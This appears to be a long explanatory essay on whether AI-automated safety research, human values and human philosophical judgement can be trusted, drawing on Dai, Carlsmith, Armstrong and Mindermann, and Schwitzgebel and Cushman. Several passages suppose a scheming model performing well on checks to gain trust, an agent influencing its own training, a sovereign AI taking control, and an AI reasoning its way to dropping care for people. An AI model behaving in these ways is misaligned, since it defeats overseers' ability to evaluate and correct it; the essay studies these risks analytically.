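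Agents may also make alien mistakes, which people would be unlikely to make and so don't look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. The example is plausible, but it doesn't show that alien mistakes are generally harder to catch. An unfamiliar mistake can also be obvious to a reviewer who would never have made it.

The third reason is that copies of one agent share their weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), training data and training process, so they are likely to make similar mistakes in their research. Human researchers share teachers and intellectual fashions, but they differ more from one another than copies of a model do. This is a reasonable expectation, but it is unknown how much more correlated the copies' errors would be.

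Agents will also produce far more research, so an assessment may draw on much more evidence, with more complicated links between studies. Bowkis and colleagues expect the volume to put reviewers under pressure as well.

Finally, the solution for a very capable system might depend on arguments that no human can follow, because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from vast amounts of data. If this conjecture about future research is true, more careful reviewing will not help.

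Reviewed AI research can be more reliable than reviewed human research even if its errors are harder to spot. Suppose 40 of 100 human studies are flawed, and reviewers catch 60% of the flawed ones without rejecting any sound ones. Of the 76 studies that pass, 16 (21%) are flawed. Now suppose only 20 of 100 AI studies are flawed, but reviewers catch just 20% of those. Of the 96 that pass, 16 (17%) are flawed, so the AI research is more reliable. If 30 of the AI studies had been flawed before review, 24 of the 94 that passed (26%) would be flawed, and the AI research would be less reliable. Bowkis and colleagues say only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than human research. This caution is right, because the answer depends on an initial error rate that nobody can yet measure for the hardest tasks.

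### Ten studies with one assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if each study it relies on reports its uncertainty accurately. A study is misleading here if it would clear an agent that was scheming. If ten independent studies each have a 10% chance of being misleading, the probability that all ten are misleading is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose all ten studies rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that they are all misleading if it is. The probability that all ten mislead is then at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher. Another 90 studies with the same assumption would not bring it below 5%, just as adding judges to a panel can't average away an error they all share.

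The difference appears only when reviewers combine the studies, because each study may still have a 10% chance of being misleading, with about half of that coming from the shared assumption and half from its own weaknesses. Suppose the reviewers initially think there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming, and all ten studies then clear it, as they always would if it were safe. Treating the studies as independent would lower the reviewers' estimate to about one in 40 billion. Allowing for the shared assumption would lower it only to about 1.2%, which may be far too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

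The figures are invented, and human research has the same problem. A careful reviewer would notice some shared assumptions, such as two papers using the same technique for looking inside a model, but others are harder to find. According to Bowkis and colleagues, a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, and these dependencies can change suddenly. For example, if a new agent learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't fails at the same time.

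Engineers who write safety cases have proposed a partial remedy, which is to draw the links between pieces of evidence as a network of probabilities. This helps only with the links that somebody has thought of. Another partial remedy is for an agent to pick a few key studies so that there is less to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement about which studies matter.

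### Safe feedback

Science has coped with poor individual judgement for centuries because later experiments expose many mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and point to physics, where hypotheses are comparatively easy to test. This correction works less well in psychology, where testing is harder. In safety research, deploying a dangerous system may be the experiment that exposes an overoptimistic assessment.

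*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effects in people. Many tasks have useful options in between. A developer who wants an AI to make money can let it trade with a virtual wallet, then with a real one, and later perhaps let it run a company. If the aim is a more capable system, benchmark scores eventually show the answer even to a vague question, such as whether a research idea is good.

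Safety research may have no such middle ground. Nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the training. The safe alternative is to reward research that looks good to human evaluators, which brings back the selection problem. Griffin considers the lack of a middle ground possible but not established, and thinks a lot depends on whether somebody can find tasks with fairly safe and fairly direct feedback. It also matters how far lessons from today's systems carry over to much more capable ones. If capabilities rise in small steps, each system is a better test of the next.

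### From checkable work to uncheckable work

The most hopeful reply is that an agent may learn to do good research from tasks that people can check, then do equally good research on tasks they can't. Joe Carlsmith makes a careful case for this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which also sets scheming aside at first.

Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. A police officer may believe a detailed alibi partly because it is consistent and partly because she doubts the suspect could invent one so consistent. Similarly, evidence about how an AI generally behaves can support trust in work of its that nobody can fully check. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 only and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence about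 how a model trained on levels 1 and 2 would do on level 3.

The target is also lower than it may sound. Carlsmith wants agents that match the best human safety researchers, whose work their colleagues already evaluate. He thinks much safety research resembles ordinary experimental science, where people have a good record of telling strong work from weak. Doing a lot of this more checkable research on how models generalise could also help with the conceptual questions that experiments can't settle. Companies have a commercial reason to solve similar evaluation problems, because they will want reliable AI work on business strategy and cancer research.

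Bowkis and colleagues are less impressed by the successes so far. Models write well even though good writing is hard to define, but people judge writing fairly well, so direct training on human feedback could explain this without models having generalized to work that people can't check. They also object to training on a substitute task, such as teaching an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it becomes good at designing new ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing and still score well.

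Carlsmith grants several of these points. People usually have good reason to think a colleague was trying to get her paper right, but they may lack that assurance about an AI. Human experts also disagree about which existing safety research is good. He is least confident about conceptual work, and notes that flaws in a safety case, unlike a failed training run, may leave no chance to try again. His test with the physics problems would also fail on a scheming model, which could do well at level 2 to gain trust.

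Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could train agents on various checkable tasks, then test them on finished research projects whose results came out after the agents' training data ends, so that only the researchers would know the answers. In another experiment, one team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would use an agent to try to find them. Either experiment would measure an error rate on fuzzy research, though only for questions that people have since answered.

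## Whether human values are a safe thing to align AI to

Even if reviewers caught every error and developers could build a system that did exactly what people wanted, the system would be only as safe as what people want. Dai doubts that what people want is very safe.

### Values outside familiar conditions

A model can do well on data that resembles its training data and badly on anything else. For example, an image classifier trained on daytime photographs may fail at night. Researchers call this change in conditions a distributional shift. Dai argued in 2018 that human values may have the same weakness, because people's moral instincts formed in a narrow range of situations and may not give sensible answers outside it.

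Dai imagines a player with a very powerful computer who discovers that her game has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures, and asks whether it is all right to shut the game down. He then varies the case. The player could first save the game, with or without a plan to resume it, or keep only a random seed from which the computer could recreate the same creatures. Other copies of the game might be running elsewhere in the galaxy, or an identical copy might be running on the same machine. She might also have a duty to prevent the creatures' suffering, or to give them happier lives than they would naturally have. Dai adds that leaving the game on is not a safe default, because if shutting it down is permissible, running it uses up resources that could do more good elsewhere.

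Intuition is little help with the later versions, because nobody has had to deal with a copied person. One participant in the discussion tried a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects to irreversibly destroying unique knowledge and experience because this deprives the rest of society of them. Under this principle, the player may stop a saved game if it might be resumed, and may delete identical copies if she needs the resources. Dai replied by imagining a universe that contains only two isolated computers, each holding one creature. One creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. It never had access to the other's experiences, so the principle gives it no reason to refrain. The participant answered that the principle was not meant for every imaginable case. That is a fair defence of a rule of thumb, but a powerful AI would need to know where the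 rule stops working.

Vladimir Slepnev, another participant, drew nearly the opposite lesson, that reflection is the dangerous part and instinct is the safety check. He thinks that if a theory of society implies that killing a class of people would bring about a golden age, the gut feeling that mass killing is wrong should override the theory. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, and later suggested that intuition and deliberate reasoning should check each other. This seems better than relying on either alone, but it works best when the theory's victims and methods are familiar, since closing a program that contains a billion simulated creatures may not feel like killing.

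The comparison with trained models may be too pessimistic, because at least one human drive still works well in new conditions. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points out that people successfully pursue prestige through decades-long careers unlike anything in the ancestral environment. The post also considers whether this success is an illusion, since people may use the word "status" only for the parts of an ancient drive that survived the change. Becoming very good at an obscure hobby may be an example of the drive misfiring. Even if the drive for status did carry over, it doesn't follow that moral judgement will.

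### A person with an AI's power

Comparing a powerful AI's risks with those of a person in its place means imagining a person with the AI's speed and influence, which ordinary people don't have. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, restated Dai's worry in these terms, saying there is a decent chance that a person who gained a lot of power or could think much faster would do something the rest of us consider bad. Power might corrupt him, or he might get so excited about new technologies that he developed them without thinking seriously about the consequences.

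People are tolerably safe partly because others can stop them, so their ordinary conduct is weak evidence about how a system with human values and far more power would behave. Suppose a woman's values were no worse than her friends', but she thought 1,000 times faster than everybody else. In one day, she would have the equivalent of nearly three years to work out a plan and talk herself into it, while her friends would have one day to notice and object.

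Shah hoped to solve the problem by giving each AI system highly trained supervisors, from whom it would learn to consider whether humanity is ready for a technology before handing it over. Dai replied that this would give the supervisors great power, with a high risk of corruption, and that it would be hard to find training that reliably prevents this. Somebody would also have to stop everyone else from running AI without such supervisors. Training may still make supervisors more cautious, but the people who design it are likely to share some of the flaws it is meant to remove.

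Carlsmith replies instead that an AI can be safe without having values that anyone would trust with unlimited power. He contrasts an AI that safely follows instructions with a "sovereign" AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a system trusted to shape the whole future without accepting correction. A sovereign AI's values would have to be exactly right, and Carlsmith adds that even then it would probably take control away from people.

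An instruction-following AI mainly needs a firm disposition to reject certain actions. Carlsmith compares this to a moral prohibition on lying. A person who accepts the prohibition refuses any action that involves a lie, even if refusing now will lead her to tell five lies later. Carlsmith thinks an AI could have a similar disposition even if its concepts were rather alien, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough for real use although it makes mistakes that no person would make.

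He worries that, under this plan, an AI with a long-term goal and a list of prohibitions may find a harmful route that the list does not cover, and that alien motives would make its behaviour harder to predict. But if he is right about the plan, developers don't have to reproduce human values exactly to make a system safe.

Dai's objection still applies, in a different form, to an obedient AI, because whoever gives it instructions gains its power. Carlsmith hopes that people would use such systems to help make later choices, including what values to give more independent AIs. The person giving the instructions would then be in much the same position as the fast-thinking woman, unless many people had such systems and could check one another.

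### Working out values from one choice

An AI that is supposed to serve people's values has to find out what they are. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer a person's values from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to determine those values. They describe a person with two components. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation, and the planner p, which includes all her biases and mistakes, turns those values into her behaviour, π = p(R). An observer can see π, but not p or R.

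The choice between the two answers about medicines is enough to show the problem. When 70% of raters chose the confident answer A, the Bradley-Terry model put A ahead by 0.85, by assuming that people usually choose what they value more and sometimes slip at random. Other assumptions about the raters fit the same data just as well. (The paper uses choices without randomness, but the problem is the same.)

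| Assumption about how the raters choose | Value of A minus value of B | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| They usually choose what they value more | +0.85 | 70% |
| The same, but a confident tone adds 2.23 to A's appeal | -1.39 | 70% |
| They usually choose what they value less | -0.85 | 70% |
| They choose A 70% of the time, whatever they value | Any number | 70% |

The second explanation is that the raters have the same values as the careful pharmacists, who preferred B, but the confident tone misled them. An AI that adopted the first explanation would give the raters confident answers, while one that adopted the second would give them the warning. Asking another 10,000 raters would not show which explanation is right, because all four predict the same result.

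The general proof relies on the fact that for any behaviour and any set of values, there is a possible planner that ignores the values and produces the behaviour. Every set of values is therefore compatible with everything a person does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not solve the problem. They also use an earlier result to show how badly an AI could do without knowing the person's values. Whatever the AI does, under some set of values it falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

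When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. The paper's main result is that this doesn't work for inferring a person's values from her behaviour. The paper measures an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits the behaviour can be used to reproduce it, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd explanations need only a few more lines of code than the behaviour does, such as that the person values nothing and just acts this way, or that she values each thing she does for its own sake and never makes a mistake.

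Even a sensible explanation has an absurd twin. Define a reversed planner by -p(R) = p(-R), and then reverse the values as well:

```
-p(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = π
```

The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and they add very little to the program. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The further claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, though the argument for it is plausible. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree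 about what counts as a mistake. In another experiment, participants disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

One objection is that people work out one another's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned all of these from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest. Value learning therefore remains possible, but it depends on human judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem, because their answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted, and even the order of the questions can change what they report about their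 values.

It may also be unclear which of a person's attitudes count as her values. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* distinguishes wanting something beforehand, enjoying it at the time and approving of it afterwards. People may approve of exercise without enjoying it, and a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may want to close a door ten times without enjoying it. Behaviour mostly reflects what people want, so an AI that learned from behaviour might neglect what they enjoy and approve of.

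### Values that evolution explains

Even if an AI could identify people's values, those values might not be worth following. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that challenge a value on the basis of its evolutionary origin. In an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that natural selection resembles the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

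If you would be equally likely to hold a belief whether it was true or false, then your holding it is no evidence either way, and its probability should depend only on your other evidence. The effect of a debunking argument therefore depends on whether there is other evidence, such as an independent moral argument, that evolution did not shape in the same way.

Some debunking arguments target particular values, such as self-interest, retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Others target all moral values. If one of these broader arguments succeeded, developers could not avoid the problem by telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement.

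Dale and Saad say that these arguments would require drastic changes to human values but are extremely controversial. Some philosophers object that the same reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs. It may also be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of what one believes. Still, an AI could change its values in response to an unsound argument. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns in training to reject favouritism towards its makers' species because such favouritism stems from tribal instincts. It later applies the same reasoning to friends and family, and concludes that they don't matter either.

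One possible reply is that morality depends on human attitudes, so there was no independent truth for evolution to miss. Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* takes a similar view, arguing that tribes with rules such as "don't kill members of your own tribe" survived, and that morality is the name people inside the system give to those rules. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* goes further and proposes evolutionary psychology as a basis for defining the values an AI should learn.

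Dale and Saad argue that this escape only partly works. Suppose moral truth is whatever people's attitudes would settle on after fully informed reflection. A person who thinks wasting food is always wrong might give up this view if she learned how it evolved. Her view would then be false, even though morality depends on her attitudes. Debunking could therefore change what an AI should do for people even if they are the only source of value.

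Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little, because a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. In a proposed test, three members would see fabricated evidence of a suspicious evolutionary origin for the belief that early death is bad. They would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would block the killing. Requiring agreement is a sensible precaution if people can later correct a failure to act. Dale and Saad admit that this is not always possible, for example on a motorway, and Dai makes a similar point about leaving the game running.

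### Morality as a competition for status

Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists morality as a status game among its flaws, along with zero-sum desires, in which one person's gain is another's loss. If he is right, an AI that learned people's morality would partly be learning how they compete. These flaws suggest why someone might agree with the title of another of Dai's posts, *Morality is Scary*, which is listed under the Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* tag.

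Suppose ten people each want the highest possible rank in their group. If an AI helps one of them rise from eighth to second, six others each fall by one place. If all ten get an equally good AI, the average rank is still 5.5, and they may spend far more on the competition than before. An AI that tried to satisfy everyone's wish for rank could not produce an overall gain.

Human values as a whole are not zero-sum. Besides status, people want health, safety and company, and everyone can have more of these. People can also belong to different groups and do well at different things. The practical question is how much weight an AI should give to status compared with other values. Dai, who wants more discussion of status motives, concedes that discussing them openly might make people more competitive and less altruistic, at least in the short run.

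A commenter mentioned the School for Moral Ambition, a project of the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman, as an attempt to use status for good. It recruits students from elite universities who might otherwise go into consulting or finance, and presents doing good as the prestigious choice. Dai replied that he was thinking instead of studying how status and altruism are related and what goes wrong when they conflict.

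Another commenter defends the existing norms with Chesterton's fence, the principle that you shouldn't remove a fence until you know why somebody put it there. Societies may give careful philosophy low status because getting things done is usually more useful. Status also motivates many people to do anything at all, and deference to institutions helps hold a society together even when the institutions do mediocre work. The commenter fears that "correcting" these habits could cause institutions to collapse.

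This is a good argument against trying to remove status from human life, but a much weaker one for giving status-seeking people more powerful tools. Norms that were useful among people of roughly equal ability may stop working when some have an AI that can outmanoeuvre everyone else.

### What people would want on reflection

Many of these problems seem to call for the same solution, idealised judgement, in which AI serves the values people would have after thinking carefully under good conditions. In 2018 Dai described a version that uses whole-brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains. The emulated people would live together in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, where nobody could manipulate them and nothing would force them to face strange situations before they were ready. The AI's final goal would be to follow their conclusions.

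Running the emulations would probably take too much computing power, so Dai suggested giving the AI a hint that it could serve this goal for now by learning from actual people. If those people's values became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out what the idealised people would want. The plan still requires developers to specify the final goal correctly and the AI to judge correctly when people's values have become corrupted.

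Shah objected that people who think about a situation from a safe distance may understand it less well than people who are in it. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it. Christiano replied that the idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views, and Dai added that they could wait until they had found a safe way to have it. Shah accepted this and said he had misunderstood the purpose of the idealisation.

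Christiano acknowledged that idealisation can distort a person in other ways. Slepnev had pointed out that an idealised person might conclude that she was probably living in a simulation and change her behaviour. Dai had noted that she might selfishly serve her idealised self instead of the real person she was supposed to represent.

The order in which people learn things also poses a difficulty. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* asks whether someone who sets out to "learn a bunch of facts" should start with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy. Whatever that person reads first will affect how they understand the rest, and even with a perfect memory they might not judge every idea fairly.

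Suppose a woman starts with even odds on some moral view. One book, if read with an open mind, would multiply the odds in its favour by 4, and another would divide them by 4. An ideal reasoner would return to even odds after reading both, in either order. But if whichever book the woman reads first makes her more sceptical of the other, the second might change the odds by a factor of only 2. She would then end up with odds of 2 to 1 in favour if she read the favourable book first (4 divided by 2), and 2 to 1 against if she read the other one first. The same two books would lead her to opposite conclusions depending on the order in which she read them. More time to read would not correct this if she treated each new book the same way.

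Whether this is an error depends on whether people have "true values" apart from the process of reflection. The commenter who raised the problem thinks the process only approximates what people really mean by ethics, and that acting on its results with great force could be disastrous. A teenager may think she values being a doctor, train for more than ten years, and find in her first month that she hates the job. She can still change course, but a civilisation could not do so after converting the universe into whatever it thought it valued.

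A second commenter replies that humans have no true values that cover every situation. People construct new values in unfamiliar situations, and there may be several ways to do this, with no fact about which is right. The first commenter partly agrees, saying that reflection may legitimately lead to different degrees of libertarianism, for example, but should lead people to reject slavery and avoid cults. A third commenter defines their true values as whatever they would reach through a process they endorse. On this view, if the process is underspecified, choosing how to complete it is part of deciding what kind of person to be.

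The first commenter uses an analogy to show that even a process you endorse can miss the truth. Somebody asks you for the prime factors of an enormous number and lets you use any method. You soon find 2 and 7. After a hundred years of computing, you have found no others, so you guess that the remaining part is prime. The same person then suggests another divisor, which works, so your guess was wrong. Finally, he hypnotises you into believing that the answer is 2 × 2. Your method lacked crucial information, and it also needed a way to tell helpful information from harmful influence.

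The third commenter points out that the analogy assumes what it is supposed to prove. A number's prime factors are the same whatever method is used to find them, so a method can get them wrong. If values are simply the result of reflection, there is no fixed answer independent of that reflection. The commenter still thinks the analogy is partly right, because people don't yet know which process they would endorse, and choosing one can feel like trying to discover something.

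The rebuttal seems correct about the hundred years of computing, because anyone can check a proposed factor by dividing, but there is no similar check for a moral conclusion. The point about hypnosis still holds, because a person can reject hypnosis by her own standards without believing in any independent moral truth. Idealised judgement can therefore rule out some influences without picking out a single set of values. If several careful processes led to different results, somebody would still have to give an AI a way to choose between them.

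The first commenter suggests not pursuing any set of values too hard, and starting with changes that almost nobody considers unethical, such as ending poverty. People could begin this now, without a perfect theory of reflection. It still requires a standard for what counts as unethical, and the commenter considers using humanity's 2026 values to guard against later corruption. But past civilisations that had used the values of their own time in this way would probably have locked in the belief that wives should obey their husbands.

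## Whether human philosophical judgement can be trusted

Some decisions in AI oversight depend on philosophical questions that testing cannot settle. For example, any standard for what counts as unethical will have to be extended to cases nobody has met before, which is partly philosophical work. Most people who rate or audit AI systems would not call their job philosophy, and much of it, such as finding bugs in a program, requires none.

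### Two decisions that depend on philosophy

Suppose a developer wants to run ten million simulated conversations in which users insult and threaten an AI system, to see whether it stays honest. If the system can suffer, the developer needs to know how much its suffering matters and how many sufferers there are. The model might be one sufferer, or each conversation might be a separate one. If the developer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system can suffer, the expected number of sufferers is 0.001 if the model counts as one and 10,000 if each conversation counts separately. More data about the system's behaviour would not settle which way to count. The developer can't stay neutral either, because running the test and cancelling it both assume an answer.

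Developers also want systems that don't manipulate users, so somebody has to decide what manipulation is. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him stop smoking, and it reminds him that his daughter is only six. The reminder is true and relevant, but the system chose it because it would move him. This is manipulation if the word means influencing people through their emotions, but probably not if it means influence that the person would object to if he understood it, because he asked for help. Raters who adopt different definitions will label the reply differently, and a reward model trained on their labels will apply what it learned from them to conversations the raters never see.

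Carlsmith's essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* compares this kind of philosophy to handling distributional shift in a trained model. As cases get stranger, people may disagree even about what it would mean to apply a concept consistently.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai gave the general version of the worry in a short post of 2019, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. It can be set out in five steps:

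1. A good long-term future with powerful AI requires getting many philosophical questions right.
2. People find these questions hard and have not answered most of them.
3. There are five known routes by which AI could still turn out well in this respect, even assuming that everything else about it goes well.
4. Competition, poor coordination and people's own flaws make it likely that something will go wrong on each route.
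5. A good future is therefore a smaller target than it would be if developers had only technical problems to solve.

Dai started with the first three routes in the table and added the other two after other people proposed them. He describes each only briefly, so some of the conditions in the right-hand column are implicit in his account.

| Route | What has to go right |
|---|---|
| Solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI | People identify the problems that matter, solve them before anyone deploys powerful AI, and can tell that the answers are correct |
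| Solve metaphilosophy, meaning that people come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI | Somebody works out what makes a philosophical method reliable, and engineers can build a system that uses it |
| Have the AI learn philosophy from people, or consult simulated people | The people reason well enough to be worth copying, and the copy stays accurate on new kinds of question |
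| Stop technological progress after AI but before space colonisation, and think for thousands or millions of years | Nearly everyone agrees to stop, the agreement holds, and nothing corrupts people's thinking in the meantime |
| Build AI that accepts correction from its users, some of whom care about getting philosophy right | Enough users care, the AI keeps them safe and secures their share of resources, and no philosophical mistake causes a disaster first |

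The five routes share obstacles. A race between AI companies, for example, would leave too little time to solve the problems in advance, to understand philosophical reasoning or to negotiate a halt. If the routes were independent and each had a 20% chance of working, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. Dai's pessimism therefore depends on how much the obstacles overlap, which he does not estimate. The list may also be incomplete, since it has already grown from three to five.

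The first step is easier to dispute. A commenter on another of Dai's posts, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, argues that the first powerful AIs don't need to settle what is ultimately valuable, because people can produce good philosophy later as long as they keep their influence over the future. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* likewise expects people to correct themselves by default, provided their errors are small and slow enough to survive.

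Dai answers that some errors can't be undone. He says people can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but if technology made it possible to lock in values permanently, many might lock in their current ones to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. This seems right, but it supports a narrower premise, that people need good answers to the questions they are about to settle irreversibly. It would be much harder to take back political rights from a billion AI systems than to revise a developer's definition of manipulation.

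### Why nobody knows how to check the answer

People who can't find a mathematical proof can often follow one. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which Dai also wrote in 2019, compares mathematical debate to problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check even when they are hard to find. Somebody produces a proof, others may find and repair a flaw, and the debate ends. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of objections and replies that is enough to settle every problem.

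Dai also compares philosophy to a general Turing machine, an idealised computer described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Unlike an ordinary program, which prints an answer and stops, a general Turing machine can go back and change what it has printed. It counts as solving a problem if it eventually settles on the correct answer, even though it never signals that it has finished. Suppose it prints "yes", changes this to "no" after a day, changes it back after ten years and never changes it again. The solution is "yes", but somebody who looks in year 5 sees the wrong answer, and somebody who looks in year 50 sees the right one but can't know that it is final. Philosophers who keep revising their views in response to new arguments may be in the same position.

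Philosophy lacks good training data, and it has none of the advantages that led Dai to expect a similar problem in image generation to be solvable. When he wrote about that problem in 2024, image generators often drew hands with four or six fingers, but people understand the anatomy of hands, can photograph more of them and can spot an extra finger at a glance. Image generators have since become much better at drawing hands.

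A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* pointed out that good examples may be scarce either because they are hard to collect or because people can't tell which ones are good. Dai is unsure which is true of philosophy. The difference matters for oversight because hiring better editors would solve only the problem of collecting examples. Another commenter suggested that AI-generated landscapes might be as badly wrong as the hands, but that people are worse at noticing. Dai doubted this, since no artist who could paint such landscapes would draw such hands. But the same worry applies to philosophy, where a reviewer may find a fluent essay convincing and have no instinct that warns her of the equivalent of a sixth finger.

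People can know an answer without being able to verify it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable, but thinks people presumably know many things about philosophy anyway. For instance, nobody needs an experiment to know that torturing people for fun is wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks philosophical judgement is worthless, but it is less helpful on contested questions, where people who seem equally competent reach opposite conclusions.

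One proposed check is to build many different models of philosophical reasoning, compare them with one another and with careful human reasoning, and act only on answers that are acceptable under most of the models. Dai objected in the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that all the models may fail on whole classes of problems, and that nobody would test for these failures because nobody has realised that the problems exist.

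### The tree of arguments

Dai pictures a philosophical debate as a tree in which each argument branches into counterarguments, and those into further replies. The tree grows exponentially, and nobody knows how much of it people have to explore to solve a given problem.

Suppose every argument has three replies. The first level has 3 replies, the second has 9, and the tenth has 59,049. Including the opening argument, the ten levels contain 88,573 arguments. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take over seven years of full-time work.

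A reader who stops early can reach the wrong answer. Suppose an argument stands unless at least one reply to it stands, and the reader assumes that any argument stands if she has not read the replies to it. She accepts the opening argument before reading any replies and rejects it after reading one level of them. After two levels, she accepts it again because each first-level reply has a reply that defeats it, and her verdict keeps changing with each further level.

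Real debates are less extreme, because many replies are weak, some only reduce confidence in an argument, and the same points recur on different branches. A sensible reader also follows only the branches that look important, but choosing them takes judgement. If she has a 90% chance of picking the right branch at each level, she has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of following the right line to level ten. Chess players also search an enormous tree, but they get good at choosing branches because they lose games when they choose badly, whereas a philosopher who neglects the decisive objection may never find out.

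Dai adds that philosophers who have read the same literature can still reach very different conclusions. He gives no data for this, though some data exists.

### Experiments on professional philosophers

If philosophical training makes judgement more reliable, it should at least protect people from irrelevant influences. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They compared more than 300 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy to a larger group of other academics and over 1,000 non-academics.

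Participants judged several kinds of moral case, including two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. Participants who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. The researchers also found order effects in cases about harmful actions and omissions, and in cases about moral luck, where two people behave identically but only one happens to cause harm. The effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups.

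Afterwards, the researchers asked about general principles. One was the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm intended as a means differently from harm only foreseen as a side effect. The order of the earlier cases substantially affected whether philosophers endorsed the related principles. This is a bigger worry for oversight than the verdicts on trolley cases, because developers would write principles into an AI's instructions rather than verdicts on individual cases. If, hypothetically, 65% of philosophers endorsed a principle after seeing the cases in one order and 50% after seeing them in the other, then the answers of at least 15% of philosophers would depend on the order.

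In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a framing problem based on an example by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. People tend to prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain over a gamble on saving everyone, but they tend to prefer the gamble if the certain option is described as letting 400 die. Philosophers were as susceptible to the wording as other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issues being tested did no better.

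*How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise* (Regina Rini, 2015) argues that in this kind of test, philosophers and other people are not really doing the same task, because trolley cases are familiar to philosophers and new to most other people. This criticism is fair, but if philosophers were only reporting long-settled opinions, their answers should have been more stable than other people's.

Later evidence is slightly more favourable to the experts. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five known biases in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022). The ethicists showed some of the biases, but had a small advantage over laypeople in some cases.

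All these experiments measure quick verdicts on short cases, so they are much weaker evidence of what a philosopher would conclude after a year of writing and criticism, when training might help most. They are more relevant to a committee of ethicists that has an afternoon to approve a set of rules. The committee could at least control for order effects easily, by giving its members the cases in different orders and checking whether the answers change.

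### What disagreement shows

David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey sought philosophers' views on 100 questions, and 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers they invited took part. The figures below are the shares who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which theory of ethics? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Are there objective moral facts (moral realism)? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
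| Divert the trolley to kill one and save five? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Push a man in front of it to save five? | No 56%, yes 22% |

About 39% of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while about 3% took that view of the systems of 2020. The developer with ten million conversations to run could therefore find respectable philosophers on either side of the question.

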